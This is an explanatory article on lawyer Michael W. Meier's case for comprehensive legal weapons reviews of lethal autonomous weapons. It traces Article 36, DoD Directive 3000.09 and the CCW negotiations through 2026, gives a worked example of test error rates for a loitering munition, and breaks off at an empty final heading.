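# Michael W. Meier on legal weapons reviews for lethal autonomous weapons systems

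## What a weapons review is, and how Meier came to conduct them

Michael W. Meier is an American lawyer who specialises in the law of armed conflict, the rules that limit how wars are fought. He headed the US delegation at United Nations expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human help once activated. He later reviewed new weapons for the US Army. He is known for arguing that states can govern LAWS by examining each one thoroughly before use.

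The examination Meier has in mind starts from the weapons review, in which a lawyer determines whether international law forbids or restricts a weapon before a military fields it. The practice is much older than the debate about autonomy. During the First World War, the Army's chief legal office, that of the Judge Advocate General, advised that a newly designed armour-piercing bullet was lawful. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) recalled the episode in its answer to a questionnaire from a Swedish research institute. According to an Army history of 1920, pilots still hesitated to use the ammunition because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

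### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty to review weapons. A state party to the protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article leaves the procedure to each state. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but few seem to conduct reviews. Meier put the number that do at around 20 in *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, a December 2022 post on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point.

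The United States never joined the protocol, but it conducts weapons reviews under Defense Department policy. A department instruction first required them in October 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. That instruction has lapsed, but later directives on buying weapons carry the same requirement.

A state outside a treaty can still owe a duty under customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The Defense Department holds that custom imposes no duty to review weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2006 guide that Meier cites, wrote that the duty "arguably" applies to all states, whether or not they have joined the protocol. It reasons that every state is already obliged not to use illegal weapons and can hardly meet that obligation without checking what it buys. That seems a sound argument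 that reviews are prudent, but the practice of the 20 or so states in Meier's figure is weak support for a universal customary rule. Meier notes that some commentators instead infer an obligation from the practice of states that were reviewing weapons before the protocol.

For an American weapon, the outcome is often the same under the policy as it would be under Article 36, because the services follow the policy. But the U.S. Department of Defense can change its own policy, which is also narrower than Article 36. The article covers "methods" of warfare, the ways in which a force fights, as well as weapons. The department told the Swedish institute that it had no specific requirement to review new methods, so a new method without a new weapon does not trigger a weapons review. Its lawyers added that, in practice, an attorney reviewing a weapon would often look at any new method proposed for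 using it, and that senior operational commanders must have legal advisers check their plans and rules of engagement.

### The three questions

Each American military service has its own regulation for weapons reviews, and no single office conducts them all. In the Army, they are the responsibility of the Judge Advocate General, whose lawyers support the much larger process of acquiring a weapon but do not run it. Meier's post sets out three questions the reviewing lawyer has to answer.

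The lawyer starts by asking whether a specific rule in a treaty or customary law prohibits the weapon or restricts its use. Chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind are prohibited. No treaty singles out LAWS, so the answer for an autonomous weapon depends on what it carries. Poison gas, for example, would be illegal whether a person or a computer released it.

If no specific rule settles the matter, the lawyer asks whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning harm to enemy fighters beyond what the military purpose could justify. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, quoted in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, words the test slightly differently, as whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering. Autonomy makes little difference to this question either, because a bullet does the same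 damage to a body whether a person or a machine aimed it.

The remaining question is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if its nature makes that impossible. A standard example is the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan sent drifting across the Pacific during the Second World War, which nobody could aim at a particular target within North America. This test is hard to fail. A rifle passes even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd, because a soldier can also fire it at another soldier. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians might still pass if it could be used where only military targets are present, such as a stretch of open sea containing only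 warships.

So for LAWS, much depends on the conditions a reviewer attaches to an approval. As Meier describes it, part of the job is to identify legal restrictions on the use of that type of weapon and to decide whether it needs specific practical measures, such as training or rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Reviewers also examine the concept of employment, which is how the military intends to use the weapon. A lawyer might approve the weapon in the last example only for the open sea. That limit would then work only if the commander were willing to observe it, because a review that ends before fielding cannot enforce it.

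The Army's timetable comes from Army Regulation 27-53, which recommends an initial review "at the earliest possible stage", before full-scale development, and requires a final one before the Army awards the first production contract. Elsewhere in the same post Meier writes that the regulation requires only one review before fielding, and that reviews are often among the last steps. Lawyers and developers may talk informally in between, though in Meier's experience not every programme works that way. A lawyer who first sees a weapon at the end can still refuse it, but by then the engineers have made most of the choices that determine how it behaves. The current version of the regulation, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), also covers weapons that the Army buys off the shelf or rushes into the field.

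Meier wrote in 2022 that the process "has worked very well". He knew it from six years of working in it, but he was also still the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war when he wrote that. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders have little to check his assessment against.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds

None of the three questions is specific to autonomy. The Defense Department has a separate policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

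Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Most Americans in this debate use that definition. States have not settled on a common one, but the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses LAWS in Geneva, provisionally agreed on similar wording in November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Both definitions depend on what the operator does, and neither requires the machine to be sophisticated. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for radar transmitters and destroys them, arguably qualifies.

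The directive also defines two related categories. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that a person has already selected. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gave an example in July 2026. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for the tanks one by one, it is not obvious that a human still selected the targets. The classification matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's most demanding requirement.

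That requirement is approval by senior officials, in addition to the legal review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon must go through approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the first approval no longer covers them. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this rule on modifications particularly consequential. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and his notes on the new text are a useful guide to what changed.

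Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects, such as incoming missiles, not at people. The 2012 text exempted these weapons only if they were alongside the people they protected, who could walk over and switch them off if necessary. The 2023 text drops that condition. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though a recent statute requires the department to tell Congress when that happens.

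The technical criteria apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre reads it as ruling out weapons that roam without bounds. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology, and trained operators must have clear procedures for turning it on and off. Scharre thinks the revision also softened the testing standard, because the old text required testing to "ensure" that weapons would perform as required, not just to give "sufficient confidence" that they would. The new standard is probably also more realistic, because it is hard to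 test software against every situation a war might produce.

The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", its best-known phrase. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control. The Service also quotes a 2018 US government paper in which "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no single level that suits every weapon and context. This flexibility is deliberate and lets one standard cover both a missile-defence gun that has seconds to react and a drone that searches for an hour. It also makes the standard difficult to fail, because the officials who apply it decide what is appropriate.

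On 3 March 2026, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that a January Pentagon memo on artificial intelligence had "apparently" removed the directive's human-judgment requirement. That looks too strong as a claim about the directive itself, because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force three weeks later, and by law the secretary of defense must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days.

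The directive may nonetheless be about to change, or may already have changed. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gives the department 90 days to issue an updated directive and requires a review of it every year. The memorandum calls both for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable, so it does not settle which of these aims the revision should favour. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a defence bill that would set its own rules. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill stresses human judgment while largely endorsing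 the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. It is unclear whether a new version followed by the 3 September deadline.

### Meier's route to the job

Meier was an Army judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer, from 1986 to 2009, and retired as a colonel. His posts included principal deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Michael W. Meier*. A lawyer with that background is likely to think of the law of war as something that commanders apply with lawyers advising them, and Meier's later writing on autonomous weapons largely reflects that outlook.

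From 2009 to 2016, Meier worked in the political-military affairs office of the State Department's legal adviser. In that job he headed the US delegation at the Geneva expert meetings on LAWS. His statements there gave the US government's position and are not reliable evidence of his own views.

In 2016 Meier returned to the Army as its senior civilian adviser on the law of war, and reviewing proposed weapons became part of his duties. He had already defended weapons reviews before an international audience. He also published an article under his own name in 2016. He stayed with the Army until he retired in 2023.

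Meier teaches the law of armed conflict at Georgetown as an adjunct professor. He was already doing so while he advised the Army, according to a biography from those years, Southwestern Law School's *Michael W. Meier*. After retiring, he spent the 2023-2024 academic year as a visiting professor at Emory University. He also works as a consultant, and the Lieber Institute's profile, Articles of War's *Michael W. Meier*, lists his clients as including OpenAI and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon. The profile doesn't date or describe the work. The OpenAI connection is relevant to readers of his recent views on military AI, though nothing in the profile suggests that it shaped them.

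## Weapons reviews or a ban: the argument in Geneva from 2014

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with five protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. One of them, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They first discussed LAWS in May 2014, at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva. Campaigners were already calling for a ban, but the US delegation, led by Meier, wanted the members to work on weapons reviews first.

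### Meier's three statements

The American proposal developed over three opening statements that Meier delivered between 2014 and 2016. The statements gave the government's position, which was not necessarily his own.

Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, told the members in November that it was "premature to decide where these discussions might or should ultimately lead". But he suggested that if states spent more time in 2015 on how they evaluate new weapons, they could draw up best practices for developing LAWS and perhaps adopt them by consensus at the treaty's 2016 review conference. The United States did not oppose binding rules for every weapon, as Meier said in the same speech that it had long supported, and still preferred, a legally binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines.

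In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, given at the next expert meeting in April 2015, Meier (2015) again called it premature to decide where the talks should lead, and wanted states to concentrate on understanding the subject. He did not repeat the request for a document. He presented the American process for new weapons as a way to reduce risk, and said that Directive 3000.09 "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS.

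The proposal was most specific in April 2016, when Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, asked the coming review conference to start work on a "non-legally binding outcome document" describing a comprehensive weapons review. The document would set out policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states "could consider using" if they decided to develop LAWS or other advanced weapons. Meier called this an interim step and said that the document would not endorse LAWS. The request is in some tension with the repeated warnings against deciding outcomes, because in effect the United States thought it too early for any outcome except a voluntary one.

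Meier also narrowed the subject. He said the talks were about "emerging technologies", a phrase from the mandate that states had given the meeting, and so did not cover remotely piloted aircraft, homing torpedoes or existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles. But Patriot and Aegis are among the weapons that have given militaries the most practical experience of autonomy.

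He also objected to "meaningful human control", the standard campaigners wanted, because many delegations found the phrase subjective and hard to understand. The US delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. This is a substantive difference, but the complaint about subjectivity is weaker because "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful".

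### The reply from the group Article 36

The group Article 36, a British non-profit that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, prepared a briefing for delegates to the same April 2016 meeting. The group, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, welcomed efforts to improve reviews but thought they were the wrong focus for talks on LAWS.

Its main objection was that only the state thinking of acquiring an autonomous weapon would review it. That state would not have to tell anyone about the review, and other countries would have no formal way to object. A list of best practices would not change this, because no state would have to follow it.

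The group also expected reviewers in different countries to reach inconsistent and often permissive results. Only some states consider human rights law in their reviews. More importantly, international law had no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, so reviewers had no common standard for judging it. Each approval might then make the next one easier, before states had decided whether to accept such weapons at all.

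The group also complained about how states conduct reviews. The known review teams were small and consisted mostly of lawyers, who might not be able to assess complex software. They tended to examine one purchase at a time, possibly after officials had already decided to buy as a matter of policy. The group added that there was little evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. This lack of evidence proves little, because states are secretive about reviews and a lawyer could stop a weapon without the public hearing of it.

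Meier's proposal might have addressed the complaints about practice, because a comprehensive review would bring in technical and operational experts and agreed guidance could have made results more consistent. But it did not address the objection about who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested that states share their experience of reviewing weapons that already used autonomy, to help them set international limits. States had mostly offered to describe their procedures and had said little about what their reviewers concluded. By excluding existing weapons such as Patriot and Aegis, Meier's proposal gave the United States even less reason to share its reviewers' conclusions.

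### The grounds for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty prohibiting these weapons before armies fielded them. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, makes the argument in detail. It calls for a ban on developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its case rests largely on concerns about distinction, proportionality, accountability and public conscience, and a weapons review can address some of these better than others.

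On distinction, Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, often means judging intentions from cues such as tone of voice and body language. It thought it "not credible" to assume that machines would learn to do this. That forecast now looks too confident, because AI has become much better at interpreting speech and images since 2016. A particular drone might still fail to recognise a surrender through smoke, but testers can investigate that before anyone fields it.

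If the drone fails the test, the restrictions that Meier expects reviewers to identify could still confine it to places without civilians. Human Rights Watch had already argued that such limits don't last. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that a force could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies went on to use them widely in populated areas, as in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is imperfect, because those defenders were giving an example of lawful use, not ordering armies to use the weapon only in that way, but it is still a fair warning about approvals that depend on commanders respecting conditions.

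Proportionality is harder for a reviewer to assess. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. The balance can change within minutes. Human Rights Watch argued that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore rely on predictions by its programmers and manufacturer about attacks that none of them can foresee in detail.

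Proportionality is not one of the three questions that Meier sets out for reviewers, and the three Geneva statements do not mention it. The closest they come is the 2016 point that human judgment extends beyond the moment of attack. If so, a commander could weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage before launch. This seems reasonable for a weapon that will spend ten minutes over an area of sea containing only warships. It is much less convincing for one that will search a town for an hour, because civilians may move after the commander decides. Limits on time and area, such as those in Directive 3000.09, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

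The argument about accountability starts from the fact that a crime requires a guilty mind as well as an act. A machine has no mind, and no court can usefully punish it. According to Human Rights Watch, the people involved would usually escape liability too. A commander who neither ordered nor could have foreseen an unlawful attack would not be directly responsible. The doctrine of command responsibility covers superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime, but it does not apply well to a malfunction. Immunity would protect governments, and often their contractors, from victims' lawsuits.

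In his Geneva statements, Meier does not say who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. A good review could help establish responsibility in some cases by recording what the weapon cannot do. A commander who had read that a drone could not recognise wounded soldiers, and sent it over a field hospital anyway, could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable. A review would not help in the same way with failures that nobody predicted, which worry campaigners most.

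The appeal to public conscience relies on the Martens Clause, found in Additional Protocol I and other treaties. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that existing law did not specifically address autonomous weapons, so the clause applied and supported a ban. Critics replied that the clause is only a safeguard for gaps in the law, and that such gaps are rare.

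In his 2014 and 2015 statements, Meier listed ethics among the subjects for discussion but took no position on whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill. A weapons review is poorly suited to that question because its purpose is to establish what the law already forbids. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, described the objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm as a "moral red line" in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Better engineering would not settle the question, since someone who takes this view would reject even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

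None of the three statements mentions a ban. They support only the conclusion that from 2014 to 2016 the US government did not want to decide on a treaty and preferred to start with voluntary guidance on reviews. Meier's later praise for the Army's review process, published under his own name, shows his confidence in reviews but not whether he would also oppose a treaty.

### One weapon for one state, or one rule for all

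Meier himself estimated in 2022 that only about 20 states conduct reviews. The group Article 36 had counted fewer than 30 in 2016, and the difference probably reflects counting methods rather than a decline. Both figures support the campaigners on one point, that most governments that buy an autonomous weapon would have no established procedure for checking it.

A defender of reviews could reply that the number of states conducting them matters less than whether the states that build LAWS do. The United States certainly does. But the group Article 36 pointed out that nobody knew whether all the likely developers and buyers had a review process, and secrecy makes this difficult to find out. Voluntary guidance of the kind Meier proposed might have persuaded some governments to start reviews, but it could not have shown outsiders whether those reviews were done well.

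A ban has a similar weakness, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Neither the United States nor Russia joined the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Within the CCW, the rule of consensus gives both countries a veto. Campaigners want "one rule for all", but any treaty they can get may be weak or leave out the main military powers.

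The two approaches are also less opposed than the argument in Geneva suggested. If states banned weapons that lack meaningful human control, in most cases a government lawyer conducting a weapons review would still have to decide whether a particular drone fell under the ban. The group Article 36 argued that an international rule would make national reviews more consistent, because reviewers would know what states had agreed to forbid. Reviewers begin by asking whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, and a treaty would give them a rule on autonomy to apply. So the more basic disagreement is over whether each state should decide for itself how much human control is enough.

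### What became of the proposal

The review conference of December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that Human Rights Watch had also wanted, but did not produce the document Meier had asked for. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles from the GGE. One closely follows the wording of Article 36 and, like Article 36, does not explain how to conduct a review. In 2020, when Meier was back at the Army, the United States offered a list of good practices for reviews. This was closer to what Meier had asked for, but it came from one government and the others had not agreed to it.

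In 2023 the members gave the GGE the broader task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, maintained a draft that delegations called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined the two sides' ideas. It would prohibit the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also contained much of what Meier had proposed, including legal reviews, realistic testing, operator training and a new check after significant modifications. However, the draft used "should" rather than "must" for these measures, and it only encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily. On the disputed question of human control, it used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate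 human judgement and control".

The draft was less favourable to Meier's attempt to exclude existing weapons. Its definition of LAWS resembles the American one and, read literally, includes Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode, although the draft allowed that some types of system might be excluded.

By 2026 campaigners wanted stronger language on reviews. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued that Article 36 already made reviews a legal obligation and that a treaty should turn all the draft's safeguards into requirements. The campaign also doubted that realistic simulations could reliably test the more complex systems. The call for stronger language was consistent with earlier campaigning, since the group Article 36 had supported better reviews in 2016. Campaigners objected to reviews as a substitute for a treaty but accepted them as part of one.

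They seem to have got the stronger verb they wanted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of a meeting held hours before the GGE adopted its final report, the paragraph on legal reviews by then used "must". Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it read the word as reflecting only each state's existing obligations. On that reading, "must" would place no new obligation on the United States, which accepts no legal duty to review weapons.

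The chair told a preparatory meeting that the GGE had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it wanted to negotiate a protocol based on what remained. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. By then, more than 70 states supported the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm.

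That support was not enough at the review conference in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that states start negotiating rules. NPR reported that the United States proposed a five-year period to discuss optional guidelines, which is close to what Meier had requested ten years earlier. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that at about two in the morning on the final night, the text would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

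Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. The details of the last hours point mainly to Russia, though Løvold also says the United States weakened the text earlier in the week. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms that states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

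## What Meier's comprehensive review consists of: the writings of 2016 to 2019

Meier's article "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS): Conducting a Comprehensive Weapons Review" appeared in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*, Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016), alongside pieces by Paul Scharre and other lawyers and analysts. The journal posted the issue on 10 April 2016. The next day Meier, speaking for the US government in Geneva, asked states to start work on a document about the same kind of review. Because he used the same term for his own work and the official proposal, the term alone doesn't show where his views differed from the government's.

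At that Geneva meeting the U.S. Delegation also gave a separate statement on weapons reviews. The delegation said that the process meant "more than a legal review" and presented it as suitable for "weapons with autonomous functions". That is a wider class than LAWS, and probably includes defensive systems such as Patriot, which Meier wanted to keep out of the talks. The breadth is sensible because engineers have to find out how a weapon's software behaves whether or not diplomats agree to call the weapon a LAWS. A review of this kind therefore does not have to wait for a definition.

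### Why a legal check is too narrow

Later in 2016 Meier explained the American process at a round table in Sanremo, Italy. The host, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, published his remarks in *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022). Meier had returned to the Army by then, and much of his talk described government practice, though some of his answers to questions were more personal.

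In one example, the Army was buying a new handgun, and its developers wanted new ammunition for it. The lawyers asked why, and one answer was that the bullet needed a better chance of incapacitating the person it hit. Testers then measured factors such as the bullet's weight, its speed on impact, how far it went into the body and how much tissue it damaged. To decide whether the bullet would cause unnecessary suffering, the lawyers compared its effects with the military need for it and with the effects of similar lawful weapons already in use. They followed a guide that Hays Parks, one of Meier's predecessors, had written in the 1990s.

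An autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on what its sensors pick up, which may include things nobody tested, whereas a laboratory can measure most of what matters about a bullet, which will behave in much the same way on a battlefield. Meier told the Sanremo meeting that an autonomous weapon has to be reliable and predictable, and that its developers must settle those matters before a lawyer can carry out the legal review. The legal conclusion therefore depends on technical findings that lawyers are not trained to produce. This is a strong argument for a wider review, and campaigners accepted much of it, since the group Article 36 had complained that review teams consisted mostly of lawyers.

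The law that applies also depends on what the weapon is for. The U.S. delegation said in its April 2015 statement, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, that human rights law would play a vital role if governments considered LAWS for law enforcement, border control or crowd control. A lawyer who knew the weapon's design but not who would use it could miss the role of human rights law.

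### From the first request to fielding

The policy, technical, legal and operational parts of the review that Meier had listed in Geneva overlap in the American process. The same subjects come up at several points as a weapon moves through five phases, from deciding that the military needs it to supporting it in service.

Officials consider policy first, when stopping the project costs least. Hall (2017), who analysed autonomy programmes for the Joint Staff at the Pentagon, described this stage in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. The organisation that wants the weapon has to identify which functions would be autonomous, then decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. Officials also compare the concept of employment with policy and with national and international law.

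In Meier's account, senior officials then review an autonomous weapon twice under Directive 3000.09. At the first review, they look at how the designers plan to prevent tampering, protect the weapon's data and limit the damage if it fails. They also check that the testing plan is as rigorous as the possible consequences of a mistaken attack demand. Lawyers then write a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, senior officials meet again to examine the test results, the operators' controls, and the doctrine, tactics and training. The lawyers complete their final review at this point, so an autonomous weapon gets two legal reviews instead of one.

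People outside the legal office do most of the technical work. Weapons with critical safety functions go to boards of experts, who compare them with government and industry standards. Hall added that any munition the services might use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, and that the initial safety work should be complete before full engineering development begins. Reviewers judge a design against "key performance parameters", measurable requirements with a minimum value. In one of Hall's made-up examples, a system must transmit usable tracking data within two minutes. A weapon that fails to meet a safety minimum can lose its official backing, or its sponsors may have to reconsider the programme.

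Hall wanted three of these parameters to be mandatory for autonomous weapons: the protection of friendly personnel, the weapon's own ability to survive, and its exchange of data with other military systems. None of them measures how often the weapon would attack a civilian by mistake, though Hall did call for safeguards against civilian casualties and for rigorous testing. "Safety" in this engineering tradition largely means safety for the force that owns the weapon, so a reviewer concerned with distinction would have to ask for a separate measurement.

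A member of the Sanremo audience asked whether a review had ever led anyone to change or abandon a weapon. Meier gave no example. He said that lawyers would be doing their clients a disservice if they found a weapon unlawful after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and that the process brings everyone together early to avoid this. Outright rejections should be rare if this works, but they would also be rare if reviewers were too lenient. An outsider who sees few rejections therefore cannot tell which explanation is right.

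### An illustration: a munition that hunts armoured vehicles

An invented example shows how the parts of the review fit together. An army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area for up to an hour. Its software examines camera images, and the drone dives on the first armoured vehicle the software recognises, without anyone confirming the target.

The three legal questions are easy to answer. No treaty specifically bans the weapon. One of the CCW's protocols forbids weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect, so the lawyer would check the warhead, but an ordinary anti-tank charge passes. To assess unnecessary suffering, Parks's guide suggests comparing the munition with existing anti-tank missiles, which have much the same effect on a vehicle's crew. The munition isn't inherently indiscriminate either, because an army can direct it at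 a column of tanks in an empty desert.

Richard Moyes, who ran the group Article 36 and spoke after Meier in Sanremo, thought this last test left a lot undecided. He saw "a very large grey area" between a weapon that nobody can aim and one that is highly accurate. The munition in the example falls into that area. The lawyer now knows that it has some lawful use, but not how often it would mistake a tractor or a bus for a tank.

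### What 300 clean tests would show

Suppose that testers present the munition with a civilian vehicle 300 times, and it never attacks. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". One wrong attack in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

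Whether 1% is good enough depends on where the munition flies. If the true rate were at that limit, a munition that passed over 200 civilian vehicles on a busy road before it found a tank would have about an 87% chance of attacking at least one of them. Over desert with two civilian vehicles, the chance would be about 2%. Meier made the same point in Sanremo without the numbers, describing a desert with no civilians as "one level" and cities and populated areas as "significantly harder". Meier also accepted that the technology might not yet meet the law's requirements for some offensive uses.

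Meier asked whether testers of a computer-controlled weapon should run "10 thousand or 10 million tests", and left the answer to the engineers. Ten thousand clean trials would lower the limit to 0.03%, which still allows about a 6% chance of a wrong attack on the busy road. Getting that chance below 1% would take about 60,000 clean trials. No army is likely to fly that many, so most would have to be simulated, and the reliability of the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

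The calculation also holds only if each trial is independent and resembles actual use. Three hundred passes over the same tractor on the same sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Even varied tests support conclusions only about conditions like those tested, and an enemy has reason to create different ones, for example by building decoys or disguising tanks as lorries. Hall noted that operators found it increasingly difficult to predict how such systems would perform against an adversary who adapts, and that autonomous systems could be spoofed in ways that people cannot.

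In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin warned that these assessments need significant technical and financial resources, which he thought gave states a strong incentive to share information. A country that buys the munition from abroad may lack both the test range and the software engineers to repeat the manufacturer's tests, and would then have to trust the manufacturer's results.

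No rule in the law of armed conflict sets an acceptable error rate. Meier described a reasonable standard, that testing must match the possible consequences of a mistake, but it leaves officials to choose the rate. That choice is a policy decision, which is a good reason for a comprehensive review to include a policy part.

### Turning the results into restrictions

The reviewer in the example can also approve the munition with restrictions. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that a properly conducted review can restrict a weapon's use in circumstances where it cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. They also cautioned that no standard method exists.

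For this munition, the reviewer might limit use to areas where recent surveillance shows enemy armour and almost no civilian traffic. The reviewer might also shorten the search from an hour to 20 minutes, so that the surveillance is still accurate when the munition attacks. If the testers worked only in daylight and clear weather, the approval should cover only those conditions. The reviewer might also forbid launches near field hospitals, because some armies use armoured ambulances and the software may not recognise the red cross on the side.

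In Sanremo, Meier described restrictions of this kind as recommendations. They take effect only if someone writes them into the training and orders. One merit of the second senior-level review is that officials check the tactics and training before troops receive the weapon.

These limits also affect the decisions that Meier leaves to commanders. He told the meeting that a reviewer does not have to foresee every possible misuse, and that the commander on the scene should apply the law of targeting when using the weapon. This works well for a rifle, but a commander using the loitering munition has to decide before knowing which vehicle it will hit. Moyes's main worry was that weapons able to search a wider area for longer would stretch the idea of "an attack" until the commander's legal judgment about it meant very little. A 20-minute limit over a few square kilometres keeps the commander's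 decision reasonably close to what actually happens. Meier and Moyes could probably have agreed on such a limit for this munition, though not on who should set it.

Moyes also objected that reviewers examine a hypothetical use and seldom learn what a weapon does later. Moyes recalled a government that told its parliament it had carefully weighed the military usefulness of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. When asked what data it had gathered on civilian harm from its own use of them, the government had none. Responding to a related complaint, Meier said that the United States reviews a weapon again when a modification changes its function. Under that policy, an unmodified munition could go on hitting buses without triggering a new review. The obvious remedy would be to record what each munition attacked and report it to the reviewers.

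### The book chapters, and what distinction requires

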